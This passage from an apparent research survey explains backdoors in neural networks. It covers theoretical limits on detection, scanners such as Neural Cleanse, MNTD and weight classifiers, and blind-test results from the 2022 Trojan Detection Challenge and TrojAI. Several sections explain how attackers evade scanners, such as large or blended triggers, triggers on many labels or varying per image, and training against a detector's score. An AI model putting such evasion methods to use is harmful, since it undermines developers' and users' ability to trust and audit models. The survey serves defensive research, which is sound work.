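Khaddaj and colleagues' second example involves no attacker. In the original ImageNet, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures made a CIFAR-10 model more likely to answer "deer". Such features are the natural trojans that cause false alarms in scanning. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature, so every defence must make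 some assumption.

Defences rely on different assumptions, which attackers can break. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activity, but an adaptive attacker can train the backdoor so that they don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples never improve the model's performance on clean data, but correctly labelled poisoned examples can.

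The argument is strongest against a defender who needs to know whether somebody planted the weakness. A road-sign detector that a sticker can fool is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness, and its owner might want to fix both kinds. But a developer can't delete every unusual feature from the training data, because models need many rare features to do well on new examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that a successful attack's trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. If *g*(*k*) is the average output on those examples after training on *k* examples with the feature, the strength at *k* is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). An attacker needs a small number of examples to change the output a lot, so the trigger's strength must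 be high for some *k*. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

They prove that, if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a sufficient margin and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example well enough, solving an optimisation problem identifies exactly the poisoned examples. The exact problem is too slow to solve, so they used an approximation in their experiments. For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 small models on random parts of the data to estimate the effects. The resulting scores separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. After they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was 83% to 85% for all eight attacks, compared with as low as 11% before. Clean accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points.

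The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Training sets half the size of the original already contained so many poisoned images that adding another barely changed the output, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller training sets restored the measured strength. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose this because they had planted the trigger themselves. The method also cannot help someone who has only the finished model.

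### A game about one suspicious input

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can tell when an input triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and a clean function *f*, which labels each input 0 or 1.
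2. Chance picks one input, *x**, from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function *f**, which must differ from *f* on *x** and may differ on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the function in full and see how it labels any number of random inputs. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that almost always wins, even when the attacker knows it.

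Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the random choice in step 2 makes the defender's task much easier. Christiano and colleagues include it because the defender could not win without it. The attacker could start with a "clean" function that has an odd exception at *x** and call the version without the exception backdoored. The defender would then have to flag a normal answer as backdoored.

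With unlimited computing time, whether a backdoor can be detected depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points in increasing order as 1, 0, 1.

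Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of one half and 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender uses the suspect function to label a modest number of random inputs, predicts the suspicious input's label from them, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. Each sample is small enough to have at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered labels. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's label for the suspicious input, the defender flags that input.

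The constants in their proof imply that the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time when the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. If the backdoor may change one answer in a thousand, the guarantee is no better than chance. A backdoor that changes fewer answers is harder to catch with ordinary accuracy tests but easier to recognise in this game. However, large neural networks can have an enormous VC dimension, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee for them only if the backdoor changes an extremely small share of answers.

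The general strategy also takes exponential time. If a class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that a fast algorithm can usually learn a close approximation from a reasonable number of examples, the defender can use that algorithm to win efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse doesn't hold by constructing a somewhat artificial class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn.

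Decision trees show how defence can be easier than learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 30 different questions applies to only one input in 2³⁰. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger usually has to lead to a leaf this deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes through 30 or more questions less than once in a million times. The defender can run the tree once and flag the input if the path is unusually long, without learning anything.

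Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all reasonably sized circuits is not efficiently defendable. These circuits are made of simple logic gates and can carry out any efficient computation, including a neural network's. Even a defender who has the complete circuit and the triggered input has no efficient strategy for detecting the backdoor that does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

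The clean function in that proof is a scrambled pseudorandom function, whose labels look random to anyone without the key, so it is unlike a practical task such as detecting road signs. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every possible model, but not one that works for the models people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it could well produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how a model was made may help even when inspecting the model doesn't.

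### Cleaning an answer without detecting anything

A defender could remove a backdoor without finding out whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. Their paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, is a follow-up to the undetectability paper and shares two of its authors.

Suppose the correct answer to a task is always 3*a* + 2*b* + 1, and a supplier's model gets this right on nearly all inputs. For the input (1, 1) the answer should be 6, but a backdoor makes the model output 100. The defender instead queries two other points on a straight line through (1, 1), say (3, 2) and (5, 3), and the model outputs 14 and 22. Since (3, 2) is halfway between (1, 1) and (5, 3), the correct answer at (1, 1) must be 2 × 14 − 22 = 6.

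The backdoor might also affect one of the two chosen points, so the defender repeats the calculation with other random pairs and takes the median, which a few wrong results have little effect on. This is an example of random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s in which a program solves one particular instance of a problem by solving random instances of the same problem.

It works because each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range, so an attacker who knows which answer to corrupt still doesn't know which points the defender will query. Corrupting enough answers to spoil most of the pairs would noticeably lower the model's accuracy, which the defender can check beforehand on a small random sample. Averaging over noisy copies of an input lacks this protection, because the attacker can corrupt all the points near one input with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

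Cleaning the answers this way makes them less precise. If each of the model's answers in the example could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by 0.3. The error grows with more inputs, because nearly all the space in a high-dimensional region is close to its edge. The two random points then tend to lie far from the target and, relative to that distance, close together, which magnifies small errors. For a linear function of *n* inputs, the basic method guarantees an error of at most *δ* if nearly all the model's answers are accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*). With 100 inputs, the model has to be 2,000 times as accurate as the cleaned answer. However, the defender needs no correctly labelled examples to do the cleaning, and the number of questions doesn't grow with *n*. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to *n*.

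Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the defender queries the model at *d* + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the outputs. The error can grow by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)^*d*, where *n* is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is 729 million. The method is mathematically sound, but few models would be accurate enough for it to be usable.

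They also consider Fourier-heavy functions, which are yes-or-no functions made up of a sum of simple terms that all have substantial weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. For these functions, the defender can recover an entire clean model by querying the suspect model to find which terms matter, then measuring their weights on fresh, correctly labelled data. The list of terms would be the same whether the supplier was honest or malicious, so the attacker has practically no influence on the result.

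These guarantees hold even if the supplier is dishonest, but they require the correct answers to be close to a function of the right type and the inputs to be spread evenly over their range. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a defender who can only query the model needs some condition of this kind. If the correct labels follow no pattern, the answer for one input gives no information about any other, and cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one.

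This doesn't contradict the signature proof, because a defender who has cleaned every answer still doesn't know whether the supplier cheated. But applying the method to the stop-sign detector would require a formula that connects the correct label of one road sign to the labels of a few random images, and none is known. Photographs also aren't spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels.

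## How does a scanner look for a backdoor in a finished model?

Researchers developed most scanning methods on image classifiers, which have a fixed list of answers and take inputs that a program can adjust gradually. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would act as a trigger in the suspect model. The main alternative is to train a classifier on many models, some clean and some backdoored, and use it to classify the suspect model. A few simpler tests require only the suspect model.

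### Searching for a trigger label by label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known inversion method. For each label, it estimates the smallest change that makes the model give that label to nearly every image, then checks whether one label needs a far smaller change than the others. Such a label suggests a backdoor, because a sticker is enough to make a backdoored sign detector label every picture a speed-limit sign, while no small change does this to a clean detector.

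It describes a change with a mask *m* and a pattern *d*:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Here *x* is the original image and *d* holds the replacement colours. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its colour, at 1 it takes the pattern's colour, and at 0.5 it becomes an equal mix. For a label *t*, a gradient search over a set of clean images looks for the *m* and *d* that minimise

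loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model *f* outputs *t* with high confidence. The second penalises the size of the mask, |m|, which is the sum of its entries and roughly counts the replaced pixels. Without the penalty, the search could paste a picture of a speed-limit sign over every image. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the change still works on more than 99% of the images.

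Suppose a model has ten labels, and the searches end with masks of size 90, 85, 95, 100, 88, 92, 97, 83, 94 and 20. The last one looks suspicious, and Neural Cleanse measures how suspicious using the median absolute deviation:

1. The median size is 91.
2. The distances from the median are 1, 6, 4, 9, 3, 1, 6, 8, 3 and 71, and their own median is 5.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to the standard deviation of a bell curve, and gives about 7.4.
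4. The last label's anomaly index is 71 / 7.4, or about 9.6. The threshold is 2, and the next-smallest mask (83) scores only 1.1.

Only unusually small masks count as signs of a backdoor. An ordinary standard deviation would have given the last label a score of only 2.8, because the outlier itself increases the standard deviation.

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. One model recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and its trigger was a white square of 16 pixels. The search recovered a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. In two face-recognition models, which other researchers had backdoored by a different method, the recovered masks still triggered the backdoor, although they were in the wrong place and less than a sixth of the real trigger's size.

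The threshold is fairly loose. If the mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of labels would fall below it by chance, and roughly one in five clean models with ten labels would have at least one label flagged. Half a dozen clean models are too few to show how often this happens. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the right label and 23 others. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra flags are still useful because those labels are easier to force than the rest.

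### When the mask isn't small

Neural Cleanse works if the trigger is small, the same on every image and aimed at only a few of the labels, but an attacker can choose a trigger that doesn't meet all of these conditions.

The simplest way to evade the scanner is to use a bigger trigger. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign images, detection failed once the square exceeded 14 by 14, or about a fifth of the image. People would notice a square that big, but a trigger can also cover the whole image faintly. Blending a pattern into every pixel at 10% strength gives a mask of size 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. That would be the largest mask in the ten-label example, so the scanner would miss the backdoor unless it found a smaller trigger with the same effect.

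Backdooring many labels also defeats the outlier test. If five of the ten labels had masks of size 20, the median would drop to 56, the scaled deviation would rise to about 53, and each backdoored label would score only 0.7. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The searches still recovered those triggers correctly, so someone who looked at the masks could have spotted triggers that the outlier test missed.

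A single trigger can also affect every label. Gu and colleagues built a digit classifier that read each digit as the next one up when the trigger was present. Such a trigger doesn't send all images to one label, so the search has no universal change to find. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52 on backdoors of this kind, which is practically chance.

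Other triggers work only on certain images, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs. To find these, the defender can search every pair of original and target labels, which Wang and colleagues did successfully on a digit classifier. But a model with 1,283 labels has 1.6 million pairs. At the 14.6 seconds per search that they report, checking every pair would take about nine months on one graphics processor, while the ordinary scan takes 5.2 hours. They suggest testing labels in groups to reduce the computation, but leave a detailed evaluation to later work.

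The pattern may also vary from image to image. Neural Cleanse uses a fixed pattern *d*, while *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) writes the pattern as *p*(*x*), a function of the image. An attacker's program could then compute a different faint pattern for each photograph, and a search for one pattern that works on all of them may not find a small one. The digital-signature backdoor described earlier is an extreme case.

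Reese and colleagues describe two later approaches that search inside the network instead of among the pixels. Neuron-based methods look for neurons that switch the model's answer when active, then construct an input that activates them. Representation-based methods, such as FeatureRE, look for the change a trigger causes in the network's internal features. This can reveal a trigger such as a photo filter, which alters every pixel but may shift the internal features in much the same way each time. The neuron search can be slow on large models, and the feature search may not carry over well from one architecture to another.

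These methods still assume that the backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern inside the network, and an attacker can try to prevent that too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that adds random noise to a classifier's weights and hides a sparse signal in it. The paper proves that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise is as hard as sparse PCA detection, which involves finding faint patterns in noisy data. Methods that read the weights may therefore also miss such a backdoor.

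### Learning from a population of models

A defender who can't say in advance what a backdoor looks like can train a classifier on examples, each of which is a whole model. Xu and colleagues' version, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), works as follows:

1. The defender trains 2,048 clean "shadow" models and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspect. A program picks each backdoor's trigger shape, position, pattern, transparency and target label at random.
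2. The defender runs every shadow model on the same ten inputs, which start as random noise. If the task has ten labels, each model returns ten probabilities per input, or 100 numbers in all.
3. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from those 100 numbers whether a model has a backdoor. At the same time, a gradient search adjusts the ten inputs to make the answers more informative.
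4. The defender runs the suspect on the finished inputs and passes its 100 numbers to the meta-classifier.

MNTD's test inputs don't have to contain the trigger or be recognisable. MNTD also doesn't need the suspect model's weights, so a customer could use it through a provider's interface, as long as the interface returns a probability for every label.

The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 2% of each dataset, while the attacker had 50%. On CIFAR-10 images, the clean shadow models were only 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. Even so, the meta-classifier's average AUROC was 0.97 across image, speech, electricity-meter and text tasks. It was at least 0.98 on backdoors that affect every label, although none of the shadow models had a backdoor of that kind. This suggests the meta-classifier learned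 something more general than the attacks it was trained on.

MNTD took about 14 hours to prepare for a digit-recognition task, and then scanned each model in under three thousandths of a second. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation but took 57 seconds per model, so it is faster for a buyer checking one model. MNTD takes less total time after about 860 models, a number that a hub with thousands of similar classifiers might reach.

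An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its ten inputs can add its suspicion score to the training loss to train a backdoored model that looks clean. This attack always worked against the basic version. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuning only the inputs, which takes little compute because the shadow models can be reused. Against attackers who knew the procedure but not the weights, this version's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

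### Reading the weights directly

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, run no inputs at all. They treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and compute a score:

score = b + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Training on labelled models sets the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* so that backdoored models get high scores and clean ones get low scores. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the model is backdoored.

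A network can have tens of millions of weights, while the defender may have only a hundred example models, so the classifier could easily learn coincidental patterns. Huster and colleagues therefore keep only the 1,000 weights that, each taken alone, best separate the two groups. They also divide each layer's weights by their standard deviation. If all the models started from the same public model, they first subtract that model's weights, which leaves only the changes from fine-tuning.

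The method compares the same position in every list, but the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has three neurons with incoming weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9. Another training run might produce the same neurons in the order 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, with the next layer's weights rearranged to match. The two networks produce identical outputs for every input, yet their lists differ in every position. Sorting turns both lists into −0.5, 0.2, 0.9, so that in every model the first number is the smallest weight and the middle one is the median.

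Sorting discards the information about which neurons connect to which, but it improves detection for networks trained from random starting weights. On one set of traffic-sign models, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. Networks fine-tuned from a common model probably keep most of their neurons in the same places, so sorting removes useful information. In one test, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

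Scanners use a reference population because nobody knows a universal sign of a backdoor in the weights. Huster and colleagues found that, in one set of image classifiers, average weight size identified backdoored models no better than guessing, even though such models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that received the weight size of each layer separately was right 64% of the time. The weights therefore contained some information about the backdoor, but finding it took labelled examples.

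Their method generally needs about 50 example models that have the same architecture as the suspect model and otherwise resemble it. With sorting, a detector trained on one kind of trigger recognised another kind well on small clothing classifiers, but it failed in a competition round where the test models differed more from the training models. Differences in how models were trained can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. In its tests, two clean models exceeded the detection threshold because they had a lower learning rate, until the method corrected for the size of the changes. Someone who downloads a stranger's model often doesn't know how it was trained, so they can't be sure their example models resemble it closely enough.

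Spare capacity also makes backdoors harder to detect. Reese and colleagues explain that if a network needs nearly all its weights for its task, it has little room for a backdoor, so tampering tends to stand out. In an oversized network, the changes can spread across weights that hardly affect the main task. Huster and colleagues suggest using models no larger than the task requires, which would also help a buyer who never runs a scanner.

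A defender who trains only clean models doesn't have to guess which attacks to imitate. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) fits a statistical model to the weights of clean networks and flags any network that is unlikely under it. Results can be erratic. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of MNTD on only clean shadow models, it was almost perfect on electricity-meter data but no better than chance on film reviews. A model can be unusual for many reasons, and without backdoored examples the classifier can't learn which of them indicate a backdoor.

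*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) scores an image classifier by its median distance from a pool of clean models, and uses backdoored models only to decide how large a distance is suspicious.

### Testing one model on its own

Some tests need no other models. One developed in the TrojAI programme uses only the last layer, where each label has its own row of weights. A backdoored model must assign the attacker's chosen label to images of every kind once they carry the trigger, so positive weights tend to accumulate in that label's row. The defender adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next by the full range. If nine sums range from 2 to 3 and the tenth is 6, the result is (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. For ten values, chance would rarely produce more than about 0.47.

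This method needs almost no computation and no data. It is designed for a trigger that sends every image to one label, and it requires the features entering the last layer to be non-negative, as they are in most common image networks. Reese and colleagues note that a large set of known models would still help in choosing the threshold, because the natural variation between rows differs by architecture and dataset.

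Other single-model tests examine the model's outputs. *Model X-ray* (2024) examines the boundaries between labels and reports that a label targeted by a backdoor takes up an unusually large share of the space. It is meant for customers who can only query a model. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tests models that draw boxes around objects. It counts how often the model predicts each class before the usual step that removes overlapping boxes, then compares those counts with the class frequencies in the training data. The defender needs a few clean images and must rely on the supplier to report those frequencies honestly.

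Distillation gives the defender a second model to compare with the suspect. The defender runs the suspect on clean images and trains a student model to reproduce its answers. None of the images contains the trigger, so the student has no examples of the backdoor to copy. The defender can then search for a small change to the images that makes the suspect give a particular label but doesn't change the student's answer. Lukas and Kerschbaum used their repaired copy in much the same way to screen out natural weaknesses.

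The defender's images don't need labels, because the suspect model labels them. But there must be enough images to train a reasonable copy, since a poor copy will disagree with the suspect for many reasons other than a backdoor. A natural trojan can also look planted. If the suspect learned to associate tennis balls with a label and the defender's images contain no tennis balls, the copy won't learn the association, and the two models may disagree when a tennis ball appears.

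The opposite error, missing a real backdoor, happens when the trigger occurs in the clean images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) explains that distillation erases artificial triggers because they are absent from the data, and shows how an attacker can instead look for patterns that occur there naturally. The student learns such a backdoor too, so comparing the two models doesn't reveal it. Using different images from the supplier's would make this harder for the attacker, but the copy would be less faithful.

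### What a positive result is worth

| Method | Access to the suspect | What else the defender needs | Computation | A positive result shows that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean, labelled images | One search per label, taking seconds to minutes | A small change forces one label |
| MNTD | Output probabilities | Clean data for the same task | Hours of preparation per task, then milliseconds | The answers resemble those of backdoored models |
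| Linear weight classification | Weights | About 50 labelled models of the same architecture | Training or obtaining those models, then very little | The weights resemble those of backdoored models |
| Last-layer test | Weights | Nothing | Very little | One label's weights are unusually large |
| Distillation test | Outputs for copying, weights for the search | Many clean images, without labels | A training run and a search for each suspect | A change fools the suspect but not its copy |

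Trigger inversion gives the most useful evidence, because anyone with the model can check it. The defender puts the recovered pattern on fresh images and counts how often the model's answer changes. If it nearly always changes, the model has a dangerous weakness, though an attacker may not have planted it. Finding one trigger also doesn't rule out others. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label, a single run found only one.

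A weight classifier estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the trigger. That probability is weak evidence for accusing a supplier, and it gives the owner little idea of what to repair.

Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen models and inversion to check the ones it flags. Neural Cleanse takes 57 seconds per digit classifier, so running it on 10,000 of them would take 6.6 days. If a quick screen flagged 5% of them, checking those would take about eight hours. The defender would then have a working trigger for some of the flagged models, but would miss any backdoored model that passed the screen.

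## How did scanners do in blind tests?

Researchers usually test a scanner on models they built themselves, so they know what kinds of backdoor the models contain. In a blind test, organisers build the models and keep secret which ones have backdoors, while outside teams supply the scanners. Two of the largest blind tests were a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022 and IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026.

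### The 2022 challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that 70 teams entered. For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 small image classifiers on four standard datasets and put backdoors in half of them. They gave entrants a third of the networks, labelled as clean or backdoored, and tested them on another third, unlabelled. The triggers were either small patches, or patterns blended into the whole image. The organisers made the backdoored networks harder to detect by keeping them similar to clean ones.

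Two other tracks used only backdoored networks. Entrants had to name the label that the trigger produces, or mark the trigger's position and shape.

| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |

Overlap is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the area they cover together. If both patches have 25 pixels and they share 11, the overlap is 11/39, or 28%. An entry with that score finds roughly the right part of the image but less than half of the trigger.

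A team can detect backdoors almost perfectly without being able to find their triggers. On three of the four datasets, the winners of the detection track did well by training a simple model on summary statistics of each layer's weights. That model may have detected traces of the special training procedure the organisers used to make the backdoored networks, rather than the backdoors themselves.

In another track, entrants trained 200 backdoored digit classifiers, each with an attack success rate above 97%, and tried to get them past three standard detectors. An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors reached, so lower was better. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.941, the organisers' own evasive backdoors 0.739, and the best entry 0.493, which is about chance.

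The scoring was flawed because entrants could gain by pushing a detector's AUROC below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.3 is wrong so consistently that reversing its scores gives 0.7. After allowing for this, Mazeika and colleagues still found that all the winning entries were more evasive than the organisers' backdoors.

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors made by the runner-up's method, which had scored 0.526. Two teams reached an AUROC of 1.0 on these classifiers, while Neural Cleanse reached 0.603 and MNTD, which learns from a population of models, reached 0.498.

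That perfect score needs qualifying, because the entrants almost certainly had labelled examples of these particular backdoors. Mazeika and colleagues don't say how they divided up the final round's networks, but their detection task supplies labelled networks by definition, and the successful final-round detector they describe is a classifier that has to be trained on some. The result is therefore good evidence that backdoors designed to fool existing detectors can still leave marks in the weights, and that a defender with enough samples can learn to recognise them. It is much weaker evidence that a defender would recognise backdoors made by a new method without labelled examples of them.

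In the evasion track, MNTD did no better than chance even though it was trained on the entrants' own backdoored networks. It uses only a network's outputs, whereas the successful final-round detector used the weights. An attacker could also respond to the new detectors. Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Game of Trojans* that an attacker who keeps adapting can substantially lower the scores of output-based detectors, even when the defender retrains last.

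### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI's teams never saw the test models. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, which the US standards institute NIST ran on models it had kept back. A public leaderboard showed the results. According to Reese and colleagues, withholding the models prevented people from solving the task by studying the models themselves, which would have defeated the purpose of developing automatic scanners.

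Each detection round normally had three sets of models. Teams received the training set with labels. They could submit a detector for scoring on the hidden test set about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned it to that set. A second hidden set, the holdout, let NIST check for this. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector outputs a probability that each model has a backdoor, and its penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time gives an average penalty of 0.69, and the target was half that. The penalty for calling a clean model backdoored is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, so teams put a lot of work into adjusting their detectors' confidence, which doesn't help separate backdoored models from clean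 ones.

In a round on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, one team's detector gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92. It had the round's best cross-entropy (0.147) and an AUROC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions had the best AUROC (0.992) but a worse cross-entropy (0.244). TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure.

The table below shows the AUROC of the better detectors in 16 rounds. To qualify, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUROC of at least 0.85. In the rounds marked with an asterisk, the testers relaxed these thresholds so that they had detectors to analyse.

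| What the models did | Round | Teams over the bar | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified traffic signs | Feb 2021 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Classified traffic signs | Sep 2022 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Located objects in images | Aug 2022 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Located objects in images | Feb 2023 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Judged the sentiment of reviews | Apr 2021 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Found names in text | May 2021 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Answered questions about a text | Sep 2021* | 3 | 0.88 |
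| Answered questions about a text | Aug 2023 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Did one of the three text tasks above | Jan 2022 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Detected malicious PDF files | Dec 2022 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Detected malicious Android apps | Nov 2023 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Detected malicious network traffic | Mar 2024* | 1 | 0.81 |
| Detected malicious Windows programs | Aug 2024* | 2 | 0.72 |
| Crossed a grid world with lava | Aug 2023 | 5 | 0.99 |
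| Solved a memory task in a grid world | Sep 2024 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Moved a simulated robot safely | Oct 2024 | 4 | 0.95 |

The models in the last three rows learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The averages leave out every detector below the bar, so they make the detectors look better than they were as a group. The number of teams that cleared the bar is therefore also useful. In object detection it fell from ten to one within six months, though the average hardly moved. Detectors did far worse on large language models than in any of these rounds.

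Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models with a reference set to compare against. The 2022 challenge roughly met those conditions, and detectors that analysed the weights won it.

### Learning the round instead of the backdoor

One team's submissions to the February 2021 round show how a detector can overfit to its training models. The team's first detector did poorly, and the next three did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout. The fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass. In the cases the testers examined, detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout, so the teams don't seem to have tuned them to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

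Detectors had more trouble with models from other rounds. The testers took detectors from three rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from all three. Although all the models classified synthetic traffic signs, one team's December detector did well in its own round and poorly in the other two. Another team improved over time. Its earlier detectors had failed on the February models, but some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones.

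Moving detectors between domains was harder still. A detector built for one kind of model often couldn't run on another, and Reese and colleagues report that adapting an approach from images to text took the teams significant work. Old detectors couldn't load the September 2022 traffic-sign models because the underlying software had changed.

To find out what made some models harder to judge, the testers compared each detector's right and wrong answers with the settings they had used to build the models. Detectors usually coped with different datasets and with well-known architectures, but often not with different training settings or triggers:

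| Round | Easier models | Correct | Harder models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Aug 2022 | Under 4 passes through the training data | 94% | 4 or more passes | 75% |
| Traffic signs, Sep 2022 | More than 15 classes | 87% | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| Names, May 2021 | All other models | 90% | Backdoored with one type of word trigger | 47% |
| Mixed text, Jan 2022 | All other models | 86% | Backdoored with one type of phrase trigger | 32% |

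The detectors in the last row had an average AUROC of 0.88, yet they missed about two-thirds of the backdoors with that type of trigger. An attacker who discovered this could use that type and evade detection much more often than the leaderboard scores suggest.

These results are hard to turn into general rules. Longer training made models harder to judge in both object-detection rounds, but in the traffic-sign round of February 2021, the models that were harder to judge had trained for less time. The testers also had few models for the number of possible combinations of settings, with about 300 representing some 900 million in the traffic-sign round.

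In September 2022, detectors were more than 20 percentage points less accurate on backdoored models that had no filter triggers. Small patches were harder to detect than photo filters, probably because the teams had moved on to methods that don't depend on the size of the trigger. The design of Neural Cleanse would suggest the opposite result, since a search for small masks should struggle with a filter that changes every pixel.

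### Combining detectors from different teams

Combining detectors can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Reese and colleagues tested this on 11 rounds. They took each team's best detector and trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in every round but one:

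| Round | Best single detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020, traffic signs | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| December 2020, traffic signs | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| February 2021, traffic signs | 0.322 | 0.228 |
| May 2021, names in text | 0.297 | 0.164 |
| August 2022, objects in images | 0.247 | 0.210 |

A detector would get a cross-entropy of 0.300 if it always gave the correct answer a probability of 74%, and 0.204 if that probability were 82%.

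Much of the benefit of combining detectors came from using more than one team's work. For the December 2020 round, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams and reached a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models. Combinations of a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the team. A defender wouldn't need to run all 17, because five well-chosen detectors did practically as well, at 0.149.

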